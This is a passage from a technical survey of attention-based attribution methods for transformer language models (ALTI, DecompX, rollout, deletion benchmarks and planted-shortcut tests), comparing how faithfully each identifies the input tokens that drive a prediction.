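Here ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries, which limits the influence of very large ones. Suppose two tokens contribute (2, 1) and (−1, 1), so the output is (1, 2). Their Euclidean lengths are 2.24 and 1.41, so a length-based score gives the second token 39% of the credit. Its distance from the output is |1 + 1| + |2 − 1| = 3, which equals the size of the output, so its ALTI score is zero. That score makes sense if we want to know which tokens the output resembles, but it doesn't reflect that the second token lowered the first entry from 2 to 1.

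ALTI then multiplies these contributions through the layers, as rollout does. To test it, Ferrando and colleagues removed the highest-ranked tokens, up to half of the input, and measured the average fall in the predicted class's probability. They also measured the fall when they kept only those tokens, where a smaller fall is better. The results for BERT are below.

| Method | Remove top tokens, SST-2 | Remove top tokens, IMDB | Keep only top tokens, SST-2 | Keep only top tokens, IMDB |
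|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.074 | 0.090 | 0.270 | 0.185 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.207 | 0.125 | 0.117 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.308 | 0.044 | 0.031 |

Both successors beat rollout by a wide margin, and ALTI does best in every column. A separate comparison changed only the measure, from lengths to distances, and the fall on SST-2 grew from 0.13 to 0.30, so the gain comes from taking direction into account.

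Ferrando and colleagues also found that ALTI's rankings agreed more than gradient rankings did across ten BERT models trained from different random starting points. They count this in ALTI's favour, but it is weak evidence of faithfulness, because models that make the same predictions may reach them in different ways. ALTI also leaves out the final classifier, so like rollout it gives the same ranking whichever answer is being explained.

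### Carrying the vectors up to the answer

GlobEnc and ALTI still reduce each contribution to one number before multiplying across layers, so they can fail in the same way as rollout. If layer 1 writes a large vector from "delicious" and the layer 2 head that attends there doesn't use the vector's direction, both methods assign a strong link.

Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, avoid this by never converting the vectors into numbers until the end. They write each vector in the model as a sum with one part for each input token k:

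x_i = Σ_k x_{i←k}

At the input, a token's vector has only one part, its own embedding. Each layer then transforms every part separately, with the attention weights and the spread used in normalisation held at their actual values, so the transformed parts still add up to the layer's output. The layers' constant terms belong to no token, so the method divides them among the parts.

The feed-forward layers are harder because their neurons aren't linear. DecompX replaces each neuron's response with a straight line through zero and the point where the neuron operated. If a neuron's total input is 2 and its output is 1.9, every part of the input is multiplied by 0.95, so the parts sum to the true output. But this is one of several ways to divide the credit, and it can go wrong. Some neurons pass on positive inputs and otherwise output zero. If one token contributes 3 to such a neuron's input and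 another contributes −4, the output is 0 and both tokens get zero credit, although the neuron would have output 3 without the second token.

DecompX also passes the parts through the final classifier. This gives each token a positive or negative share of each class's logit, and the shares add up to that logit. In one example where BERT judged that one sentence follows from another, GlobEnc and ALTI highlighted the words "or bolted". DecompX shows that these words mattered for the answer "contradiction", not for the one the model gave.

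DecompX was compared mainly with GlobEnc and ALTI, which had both already beaten rollout. Masking the words each method ranked highest lowered the predicted class's probability on SST-2 by 0.31 for GlobEnc, 0.42 for ALTI and 0.63 for DecompX, averaged over different amounts of masking. DecompX also led on the other three datasets. When the model saw only the 10% of tokens that DecompX ranked highest, its accuracy fell by 2.6 points from 92.9%, compared with 7.3 points for the next best method of this family.

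Modarressi and colleagues also removed parts of their method to see which mattered. Removing the classifier hurt most, removing the feed-forward layers hurt less, and removing the constant terms made little difference. Carrying vectors without the feed-forward layers or constants still beat GlobEnc. So losing information between layers makes rollout worse, and so does ignoring the output.

DecompX holds the attention weights fixed, so, like the graphs with frozen attention patterns, it would give the first "Aunt" in the "Aunt Sally" text no credit for drawing a later head's attention to "Sally". Rollout would give it some credit, because it multiplies the earlier head's weight on "Aunt" by the later head's weight on "Sally". But this multiplication doesn't distinguish a word whose content moved from one that affected where a head attended, and it would also credit a word that did neither.

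### Routes through the network

*Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) builds a graph of the path that information takes through the model, which a ranking of input words leaves out. The method starts from the vector that produces the prediction and uses ALTI's closeness measure to find which of its inputs contributed most. These inputs are the residual stream, the feed-forward layer, and each head's contribution from each source position. The method keeps the inputs above a threshold, moves down to the vectors they came from, and repeats until it reaches the model's input. Unlike rollout, it doesn't assume that all heads count equally, and it includes feed-forward layers.

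Ferrando and Voita compared the graphs with a set of heads in GPT-2 small that earlier researchers had identified by activation patching, which means replacing a model's internal vectors with those from a contrasting text and observing the change in the output. The task was to complete sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John with the name that appears only once. The routes consisted largely of the known heads, plus several that appeared in nearly every graph. These general-purpose heads disappeared when they subtracted the results for sentences with three different names. They did not compare the graphs with rollout.

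Tracing took 5 seconds for a batch of 50 examples, compared with a reported 8 minutes for an automated patching method. Tracing is fast because it reads a single run of the model, but for the same reason it doesn't test whether removing a route would change the answer. The method recovered known heads, which is good evidence for it, but only on two tasks in small models. The threshold may also miss a strong contribution that another one cancels.

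### Why early words win in language models

Nearly all these tests used models like BERT, where every token can attend to every other. In models that generate text, tokens can't attend to later ones. Abnar and Zuidema warned in 2020 that this would bias both of their methods towards the start of the text. *RIFT* (Jin, Dong and Li, 2026) measured the bias in four language models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families, with up to 4 billion parameters.

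Their prompts asked the models to look up a letter in a list of records, follow two records in sequence, recall the first of two conflicting values, or answer a question about a Wikipedia paragraph. For each of 12 tokens in a prompt, they substituted a random token of the same kind and measured how much the answer's score changed. They did this twice with different substitutes because a single replacement is noisy. On the Qwen3 models, attention flow ranked the 12 tokens exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 prompts, so its rankings reflected only token position.

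Part of the reason is that more distant tokens have more routes to the answer. A route can pass through any of the positions in between and can move forward at any layer. In a 28-layer model, the token just before the answer position has 28 routes to it, and a token 100 positions back has about 3 × 10²⁷. Jin and colleagues prove that if all links were equally strong, a token's flow would grow in proportion to its distance from the answer, and its rollout score would grow even faster.

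Attention flow has a second problem in real models. Flow from a token can enter the answer position in the last layer only from that token's position or a later one. It therefore can't exceed the sum of the last layer's adjusted weights from that position onwards, which can only shrink as the token gets closer to the answer. In the instruction-tuned Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, the flow equalled this limit exactly. Metzger and colleagues had proposed dividing each flow by a factor that makes all tokens score the same when all weights are equal, but Jin and colleagues didn't test this correction. For that Qwen3 model, it would presumably turn the score into an average of last-layer weights over many positions, which would still carry little information about the token itself.

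Jin and colleagues' alternative scores a token by its single best route, the one with the lowest resistance. A link's resistance is 1 divided by its adjusted weight, a route's resistance is the sum of its links' resistances, and the token's score is 1 divided by the resistance of its best route. In the two-token example, the first token's best route has a resistance of 1/0.4 + 1/1 = 3.5, and the second's has 1/0.6 + 1/0.75 = 3.0. The second token therefore ranks first, while rollout and flow ranked it second. The table shows the scores' average rank correlations with the measured effects.

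| Task | Rollout | Flow | Best route | Agreement between two replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up one record | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Follow two records | −0.03 | −0.50 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Recall the first value | 0.21 | −0.04 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Wikipedia questions | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

The last column shows how well one random replacement predicts the effect of another. The scores can exceed this value because Jin and colleagues compared them with the average of both replacements, which is less noisy than either one. They fixed the method, the sample sizes and the rule for success before computing these effects, so they couldn't adjust the method to fit the results.

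This is the best evidence that attention weights alone can identify important words in a modern language model, at least when the answer is somewhere in the prompt. The best route for the token that held the answer nearly always stayed at that token's position through the lower layers, jumped to the answer position at a middle layer, and stayed there. In the smaller Qwen3 models on the lookup tasks, the jump was usually at layer 20 of 28. If the model works this way, the answer word is still largely at its own position when the model reads it, and the mixing problem that rollout was supposed to solve barely arises. Consistent with this, the largest raw weight that the answer position gave a token at any layer, averaged over heads, scored only 0.03 to 0.20 lower than the best route. Using value vector lengths instead of weights didn't help.

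Tasks that draw evidence from many words, such as judging the tone of a review, could be harder for a method that follows only one route. The prompts were also short, at most 307 tokens, and every answer was a single token. Much of the correlation comes from separating the relevant tokens from the others. On the lookup tasks, a score that only marked the relevant records reached a correlation of 0.65 to 0.70. Among the remaining tokens, the best route's correlation was only 0.19 to 0.33, though those tokens' effects were small and hard to measure.

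### Answers that depend on the model's own text

When a model writes several paragraphs of reasoning before it answers, the answer position may attend mostly to the reasoning and hardly at all to the prompt. But the reasoning depends on the prompt, so an explanation of the answer has to trace that dependence through the generated text. This is the same mixing problem that occurs across layers, with generated tokens in place of intermediate layers.

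*How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) sends one unit of flow from the prompt to the answer through a network of attention weights in Qwen3-4B, giving extra weight to links that lead towards the answer. It then uses the flow through each token to decide which tokens to reinforce in training, and reports better reasoning as a result. This improvement is at best indirect evidence that the flow shows which tokens caused the answer, since a token may be worth reinforcing without having caused it. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) extends attribution to models that reason about images. It describes another recent method, FlashTrace, which scores whole spans of output and passes the credit that falls on generated tokens back to their own sources for a limited number of steps. *DeltaTrace* (2026) computes signed scores for reasoning models, so a token can count against an answer as well as for it.

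*Tokengeist* (2026) does the same for conversations with several turns. If an answer draws on the assistant's previous message, the method traces what that message drew on, and so on back to the source. On a benchmark of conversations with AI agents, this raised the share of original sources found from 18% to 87%, averaged over four models and two base scorers, one of which was plain average attention. A scorer that compares the meaning of the texts without looking inside the model also improved, from 40% to 77%. Most of the gain therefore comes from tracing the conversation step by step, which also works with scores other than attention weights.

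## Deletion benchmarks against gradient and perturbation methods

Many of the comparisons so far use the same test, in which researchers remove the words a method ranks highest and measure how much the prediction changes. ALTI and DecompX beat rollout on this test, and Serrano and Smith ran a version of it on hidden states. It avoids the main problem with rank correlations because it checks a heatmap against the model's behaviour instead of another heatmap. However, the test has other problems, and raw attention has done much better on it with recent language models than with the classifiers of 2019.

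### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The deletion test has two standard scores, which DeYoung and colleagues popularised in 2020 with a benchmark called ERASER. Let p be the probability that the model gives to its original prediction:

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the top-ranked tokens)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(top-ranked tokens alone)

A good ranking has high comprehensiveness, because removing the top-ranked words lowers the predicted probability, and low sufficiency, because those words alone give nearly the same probability. Suppose a classifier gives "what a waste of time" a 0.99 probability of being negative, and we compare a heatmap that ranks "waste" first with one that ranks "time" first.

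| Top word | p without it | Comprehensiveness | p with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "waste" | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| "time" | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.44 |

Both scores favour "waste", but they conflict when a text repeats its evidence. If the review also contained "awful", deleting "waste" might lower the probability only to 0.97, while "waste" alone would still give 0.95. Comprehensiveness would then be 0.02 and sufficiency 0.04, as they should be for a word that is enough for the prediction but not necessary.

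The scores depend on how many tokens count as "top". Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) average the scores over the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*.

### Texts with holes

Deleting words can leave text like "what a of time", which a model trained on ordinary sentences has rarely seen. If the model's prediction changes, the score can't show whether the missing evidence or the strange text caused it. The problem is worse for sufficiency, because the model must often make its prediction from a few isolated words.

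We can remove a word by cutting it out and closing the gap, replacing it with a blank token, stopping the model from attending to it, or setting its input vector to zero. Liu and colleagues average over the first three methods, which makes the result less dependent on any one kind of damage, though all three still cause damage.

In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) zeroed the vectors of some input tokens and divided the change in the model's output by the change from zeroing all of them. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, the removal scores on one model ran from 1.56 to 2.40, and a random ranking scored 1.89. These scores are hard to read as the amount of evidence removed, because blanking part of the passage changed the output much more than blanking the entire input.

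Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid holes by never leaving one. They compare the probability of the response given the actual prompt with its average probability over every token t that could stand at the same position:

score = log [ P(response | prompt) / Σ_t P(response | prompt with t) · P(t | rest of the prompt) ]

For "waste", the average would include "what a lot of time" and "what a use of time", each weighted by how likely the model makes it, so every substitute with much weight is a plausible text. But the sum has one term for every token in the vocabulary. Also, if the rest of the prompt makes a word nearly certain, as "New" often does for "York", the average consists almost entirely of the original text, and the word scores close to zero however much the model relies on it. Shilpika and colleagues tried the score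 on eight models but only seven prompts, and they say it describes the model's distribution over texts, not its decision process.

We could instead train a model to reconstruct randomly masked tokens, as Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) did with Steerling-8B in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. A mask is then a familiar sign that a position holds no information, so masking a word is a fair test of its influence. Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times more computing power. This is probably the cleanest way to keep deletion from producing unfamiliar inputs, though it helps only with models trained this way.

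the cleanest fix for the holes, though it helps only with models trained in this way.

### Multiplying attention by gradients

Attention weights have no connection to the particular answer we want to explain. Chefer, Gur and Wolf addressed this in 2021 by multiplying each weight by the gradient of the answer's score with respect to that weight. If y is the score and o_i is the head's output at position i, then

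A_ij · ∂y/∂A_ij = (A_ij W_O W_V x_j) · ∂y/∂o_i

The right-hand side is the weighted vector that token j contributes, measured along the direction that raises the score. These products are the last column in the earlier example of a head that ranked three tokens in three ways, where the token with the smallest weight came first. Chefer and colleagues set negative products to zero, average over heads, and accumulate the results across layers much as rollout does.

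AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, adapts layer-wise relevance propagation to transformers. The older method divides the output score among the inputs of each layer in proportion to what they contributed. This is harder for attention, because the head multiplies a weight by a value and both depend on the input. AttnLRP gives half of the credit to each. If a weight of 0.8 times a value of 2 adds 1.6 to the output, the weight and the value each receive 0.8. The weight's half then passes through an approximation of the softmax to the queries and keys. Words that influenced the attention weights can therefore receive credit for that influence, which they can't when we freeze the attention patterns.

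*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) used AttnLRP as a baseline for ranking attention heads and feed-forward layers rather than input words. On one grammar task, AttnLRP scored 1.23, about the same as Integrated Gradients (1.25), while the paper's own method, which learns its ranking, scored 1.51.

### Does a high weight support the answer?

Attention weights are never negative, so a heatmap of them doesn't show whether a word supports or opposes a prediction. In a review that praises the service and calls the food "horrible garbage", both the praise and the insult can get high weights, although only the insult supports the prediction "negative".

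Liu and colleagues test this by removing the token with the largest absolute score and checking whether the model's confidence moves in the direction the score's sign implies. Raw attention is always positive, so it fails whenever removing the most attended token makes the model more confident. They ran the test on nine explanation methods and eight model designs, covering text classification, question answering and questions about images. The table shows the failure rates for four versions of attention.

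| Score | Yelp reviews | AG News | Image questions (VQA 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Weight × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Weight × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that attention is poor at identifying whether a token helps or hurts. The third row suggests that this is only part of the problem, because its scores are never negative either, yet they fail far less often than the weights alone. Factoring in the gradient's size changes which token ranks first, and removing an irrelevant token raises confidence about as often as it lowers it. So some of raw attention's failures probably come from highlighting words that hardly matter rather than words that count against the answer.

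The standard scores don't detect these failures. Liu and colleagues studied a transformer that answers questions about images, comparing groups of examples with failure rates from 0% to 100%. Sufficiency barely differed between the groups, because averaging over many tokens hides one wrong token at the top. Failures also became more common as they added layers to the model. Their test also removes tokens, so it shares the problem of texts with holes, and it predates today's large language models.

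### Deletion tests on current language models

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, compared nine methods of ranking tokens with a random ranking on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model had to complete a factual statement, answer a question from a paragraph, or judge a film review. They replaced the vectors of the top-ranked tokens with zeros and measured the probability of the correct next token, then repeated the test keeping only the top-ranked tokens. The table shows the second result minus the first, summarised over different numbers of removed or kept tokens, so higher is better.

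| Ranking method | Facts | Questions about a paragraph | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP) | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |
| Attention, last layer | 19.6 | 60.1 | 11.9 |
| Attention, averaged | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| DePass (splits vectors by source) | 16.3 | 59.2 | −15.8 |
| Gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| Gradient × input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
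| Attention rollout | 2.5 | 28.9 | 7.1 |
| Information Flow Routes | −4.3 | 12.4 | −0.5 |
| Random | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

One of the two plain attention rankings came second on every task. Averaged attention nearly matched LTP on the paragraph questions. Plain gradients did no better than chance on two of the three tasks. Following Bastings and Filippova's advice to use saliency methods instead of attention would have given worse results here, since even Integrated Gradients, the best of the three gradient methods, scored below averaged attention on every task.

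Attention probably does well partly because of the tasks. Jin and colleagues found that in models like this, information about the answer word often stays at that word's position until a middle layer reads it, so the weight on that position reflects attention to the word itself. Attention's lead over a random ranking is much smaller on film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words. It also helped that Jantsch and colleagues never removed the special tokens at the start of the prompt. These are the usual attention sinks, so their large weights could not distort the ranking.

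Rollout did worse than both plain attention rankings on every task, and worse than chance on the facts task. This fits its bias towards early tokens in models that read from left to right.

LTP starts from the vector that scores the answer word and carries it down through the model, with the activations held fixed. At each head, it sends half of the credit through the values and a quarter each through the queries and keys. When Jantsch and colleagues varied this split on the factual task, token rankings were best with 50% to 70% of the credit going through the values. Methods that freeze the attention patterns send all of the credit through the values, so this is some evidence that they miss words that only influence where heads attend.

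Jantsch and colleagues acknowledge that zeroed vectors may be unlike any the model has processed. They therefore compared LTP with activation patching, which substitutes vectors from a real text, on 200 sentences like the one about Mary and John. Across the model's 1,024 attention heads, the two methods had a correlation of 0.80 and shared 14 of their top 20 heads. This supports LTP's ranking of heads, but they did not repeat the check for input words.

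Rollout also came last of ten methods in a different kind of test. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, put an irrelevant story in front of a science passage that contained the answer, and subtracted the credit each method gave the story from the credit it gave the passage. Rollout scored between −0.39 and −0.52 across four language models. But the story always came first, so a bias towards early tokens would be enough to produce this result. HETA scored between 4.25 and 5.10, but a difference between two shares of the same total can't exceed 1, so only the order of the methods is informative. The comparison left out raw attention.

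These tests evaluate explanations of a single next word. For longer answers, credit given to the model's own earlier words must also be traced back to the prompt. Suppose an answer takes 0.8 of its credit from a word in the model's reasoning and 0.2 from prompt word B, and the reasoning word took all of its credit from prompt word A. Counting only direct credit gives B all of the prompt's credit, while tracing gives A 0.8 and B 0.2. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, report that tracing improved faithfulness scores by averages of up to 40% over counting only direct credit. They set negative scores to zero to keep the sums stable, so their method can't show that a word counted against the answer.

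### How the scoring rule changes the ranking

LTP, HETA and the learned method in *Matryoshka attribution* each did best overall in the paper that introduced it. Researchers know their own method best and usually run the others with default settings. Information Flow Routes recovered known heads in its authors' tests, but Jantsch and colleagues found that it ranked words worse than chance on two of their three tasks.

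Huang and Chan found a problem with a "soft" version of the deletion test, which keeps each token with a probability equal to its score. Methods that assign higher scores keep more words, even when the rankings are identical. For example, scores of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2 keep an average of 1.2 out of three words, while scores of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 keep 0.6. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words and Integrated Gradients kept 18. The random scores then beat every established method on the sufficiency measure, with 0.132 against at most 0.089.

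Their correction raises each method's scores to whatever power makes the average equal a chosen value, so that every method keeps the same expected number of words. They repeat the test for values from 0.05 to 0.95. They also introduce Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with a softened form of attention, and compare it with existing methods on several models. The table shows average results for the ordinary deletion test, which counts how often the predicted label flips, and for the corrected soft tests. Higher scores are better in every column.

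| Method | Ordinary deletion, Llama 8B | Ordinary deletion, Mistral 7B | Soft test, keeping top words, Llama 70B | Soft test, removing top words, Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, last layer | 0.276 | 0.302 | 0.619 | 0.416 |
| Gradient × input | 0.265 | 0.260 | 0.595 | 0.372 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.245 | 0.252 | 0.601 | 0.366 |
| Value zeroing | 0.286 | 0.283 | 0.593 | 0.378 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.269 | 0.271 | 0.593 | 0.420 |
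| Random | 0.231 | 0.238 | 0.510 | 0.377 |

Raw attention comes first or second in every column. It takes 0.3 seconds per review, compared with 45 seconds for value zeroing. In the last column, both gradient methods do slightly worse than random scores.

On the two smaller models, random scores did about as well as attention in the soft removal test. Random scores got 0.779 and 0.499, and attention got 0.768 and 0.507, so the test gives little evidence about attention on these models. Grad-ELLM came first on both, with 0.919 and 0.520. But its larger lead comes entirely from BoolQ, the dataset where partly blank passages changed the output more than fully blank ones did. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM would average 0.55 on that model and attention 0.57. Huang and Chan also used the scores they report to choose how many layers Grad-ELLM combines for each dataset and model.

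The results also depend on whether the model computes new attention patterns for the altered text, as it normally does. When Huang and Chan held the patterns at their original values, gradient × input did slightly better than attention at finding words that were sufficient, by 0.582 to 0.569 on one model and 0.551 to 0.542 on the other. Holding the patterns fixed leaves out any effect a word had on the patterns themselves, which someone asking whether the word mattered would usually want to include.

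### Learning which heads to trust

These comparisons reduce attention to a single ranking, from the last layer or from an average. The strongest case for attention comes from the coefficients that Cohen-Wang and colleagues learned for each head. With these, the score for a source token s is

score(s) = Σ_h θ_h · a_h(s)

where a_h(s) is the weight that head h gives to s, averaged over the words of the response, and θ_h is that head's coefficient. Training has three steps:

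1. For each training text, block every source token with a probability of one half, and record how likely the model still is to produce its original response. Repeat this with other random choices of tokens.
2. Predict each result by adding up the scores of the tokens that remain.
3. Adjust the coefficients until the predictions correlate as closely as possible with the measured results, expressed as log-odds.

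All coefficients start out equal, which is the same as plain averaging, so any improvement comes from weighting the heads differently. With 32 ablations for each of 2,000 texts, training takes about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring a new text needs no ablations and takes less than half the time of one run, even when the software has to recompute the attention weights.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on news summaries and question answering with Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, and on the written reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They measured how far the response's log-probability fell when they removed the five top-ranked sources, and how well the scores predicted the effects of random ablations. On both measures the method consistently beat gradients and averaged attention, and roughly matched methods that run many ablations for every text. Coefficients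 learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself, and coefficients learned on single tokens also worked for whole sentences. On 4,000 questions that each needed two sources, keeping only the passages the method ranked highest improved the model's answers more than choosing passages by averaged attention or by 32 ablations per question.

This result explains why averaging can fail. Suppose one of 1,024 heads puts 0.9 of its weight on the answer word, while the others put 0.001 there and 0.01 on a comma. The comma then ranks higher, with an average of about 0.01 against 0.002 for the answer word. A large coefficient on the useful head reverses the order. The useful heads vary between models, so there is no general rule about which layers to read. In Phi-3.5-mini the large coefficients were mostly in the middle layers, but in the other two models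 they were spread more evenly.

Other recent methods also avoid averaging attention across heads. *RCStat* (2025) scores each head with a statistic computed from the text and uses only the top heads. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) trains a predictor of ablation effects for a model that reasons about images. The predictor takes one input per head, for up to 1,152 heads. It learns only from examples the model answered correctly, so it may be less reliable on mistakes, which are often what people most want to explain.

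Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge two limits of learned coefficients. The scores are additive, so they can't represent words that matter only in combination, such as "not" and "bad". Attention also reflects all the candidates for the next word. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, its heads will probably attend to the evidence for both, so the scores for "cat" will include some of the evidence for "dog".

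Another weakness of the training data is that each ablation blocks about half of the tokens, so the coefficients describe how the model behaves on badly damaged prompts. If the model behaves differently on intact prompts, the learned scores will reflect its behaviour on the damaged ones, and the deletion tests that Cohen-Wang and colleagues used to check the scores would not reveal the difference.

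## Tests where the right answer is known

Deletion tests rely on damaged texts. Researchers can avoid this by planting a clue in the training data that fully decides the label, so they know the right answer beforehand. They confirm that the trained model uses the clue, then check whether an explanation method points to it in an intact text.

The design also resembles a real use of heatmaps, which developers inspect partly to catch shortcuts a network has learned. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) imagine a cancer centre that stamps the time on its X-rays. Its patients have cancer more often than a general hospital's, so a network trained on images from both could learn to use the stamp to predict cancer.

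### Planting the clue

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, used two sets of film reviews and a set of Wikipedia comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. They enlarged each dataset by 20% with copies of real texts that contained invented tokens, and these tokens set the label. They tried three kinds of clue:

- **Single token:** "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1.
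- **Token in context:** the same tokens count only if another special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens appear, and whichever comes first gives the label.

They trained BERT and a bidirectional LSTM on the enlarged data. Every one of these models scored at least 99.7% on new texts that all contained a clue. Models trained only on the original data scored 50% on the same texts, so only the clue could have given the answer.

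An explanation method scores well if it ranks the clue tokens highest. The table shows the share of clue tokens among the one or two top-ranked tokens in short film reviews (SST-2). A perfect score is 1. The first row uses the length of the gradient vector at each word.

| Method | LSTM, single token | LSTM, in context | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, single token | BERT, in context | BERT, ordered pair |
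|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The best method for BERT was the worst for the LSTM on the two-token clues. Even a small change, averaging the entries of the gradient vector instead of taking its length, cut the scores on BERT to between 0.34 and 0.46, presumably because positive and negative entries cancel. All the scores come from one training run per model.

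Bastings and colleagues did not test attention, but their results bear on it indirectly because Bastings and Filippova had advised using saliency methods instead. That advice works only if the saliency method suits the architecture, and testing with a planted clue is one way to choose a suitable method.

### Does attention find the clue?

Zhou and colleagues tested attention on a BiLSTM with one attention layer, much like the one in Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiments. They gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. Because the labels were random, only the articles could help predict them. A classifier that ignored the articles would be right about half the time, and theirs was right more than 97% of the time.

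Nearly all the attention should therefore fall on the articles, but they received only 8.6% of it, and they make up 7.9% of the words. The average over 11 training runs was 10.3%, so attention was only slightly better than a random heatmap at picking out the articles.

A harder version added decoys. The articles in one half of each review matched the label, while those in the other half were randomly set to all "a" or all "the". When the first half held the clue, the first model's heatmap showed all the attention on the informative articles. But across 11 training runs, those articles received only 15.9% of the attention on average, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points. When the second half held the clue, the informative articles received 12.0% and the decoys about 12.6%.

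The cause is probably mixing, since a BiLSTM can pass the information that a review contains *the* to every later state, much as Pruthi and colleagues' model did with pronouns. Zhou and colleagues didn't test a version without the LSTM, which would have settled the question.

They didn't run gradient methods on the beer reviews either, so the experiment can't rank attention against them. They tested five saliency methods on bird photographs with planted artefacts such as watermarks, and these also did poorly. When the altered region covered 40% of the image, the best method, SHAP (which approximates Shapley values), put an average of 69% of its attribution there, but it should have put nearly all of it there.

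### Planted clues in language models

Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, compared attention with gradients on six language models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They included an example in the prompt that reveals the rule the model has to apply. Suppose a prompt shows that "aa" becomes "aaaa" and "hh" becomes "hhhh", so the rule could be to add two letters or to double the number of letters. Another example, in which "vvv" becomes "vvvvv", shows that the rule is to add two. The model then has to complete "i", and a good explanation should single out the "vvv" example from among ten or more.

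Each example's score was the sum of its tokens' scores, and the test included only questions that the models answered correctly. Attention generally did poorly. Gradient size did better and was often the best of the methods that need little compute, while Integrated Gradients was the worst of the gradient methods. Every method failed on three of the six tasks.

This is nearly the reverse of the deletion tests on language models, where plain attention beat gradients. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this. In a factual question about a paragraph, the model can copy the answer from the word it attends to. The "vvv" example only determines which rule applies and supplies no letters for the answer, so other positions may absorb its influence well before the model answers. Ye and colleagues also gave attention a single score per example, so their result provides little evidence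 about individual heads.

Removing each example in turn worked best, as one would expect in a test that depends on a single example, but in one task it ranked the deciding example first in only 56% of cases. Gemma-2-2B had a strong default rule in that task. Without the deciding example, it was right 98% of the time when its default happened to be correct and 0.5% of the time otherwise. So for about half of the questions, deleting the example that logically settled the answer changed nothing, although a contrary example in its place would have changed the model's answer.

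Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used a less artificial clue. They trained GPT-2 on film reviews, about 0.3% of which contained one of two actors' names. One name appeared only in negative reviews and the other only in positive ones. Putting the name from the negative reviews into positive reviews lowered accuracy on them from 84% to 54%. By patching in activations from reviews with neutral names, they traced most of the effect to a few late heads. The most important head attended more to the planted name than to random names, and its output pushed the model towards the matching label. Attention did point to the clue here, but only in heads that patching had already identified.

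### Known evidence in long texts and images

In long-context tests, researchers know where the answer is because they put it there or because annotators marked it. They can then look for heads that attend to it. A head may favour a passage for its position alone, so *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026) subtracts a baseline:

score of a head = attention from the question to the evidence − the same attention with an uninformative question

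Some heads do find the evidence, but they are spread unevenly through the model. *Magnifying What Matters* (2026) tested four models that read text from images on four question-answering datasets. In every combination, attention in the second half of the layers ranked the evidence better than attention in the first half or over the whole model. Averaging over all layers, a common default, therefore understates how well attention can rank the evidence.

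*Look at Where You Think* (2026) disabled eight selected heads of Qwen3.5-4B, a model that reasons about images, and accuracy fell from 52.6% to 36.8%. Disabling random heads in the same layers did not change accuracy. When the answer depended on one small object, the selected heads also concentrated on that object far more often in questions the model got right. These results are good evidence that the heads' attention helps to produce the answer.

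A model can attend strongly to the evidence and still use it poorly. In *MMLongCite* (2025), Qwen2.5-VL-7B did well when it attended to the evidence and cited it correctly, but its accuracy fell to about 39% when it attended to the evidence and cited it poorly. This is a reason to be cautious about *LongCrafter* (2026), which places the key document at different positions among 20 and presents higher average attention to it as a sign that training has taught the model to locate evidence. The models may well have learned that, but higher attention alone doesn't show it, because whether attention explains what a model is doing is the question at issue.

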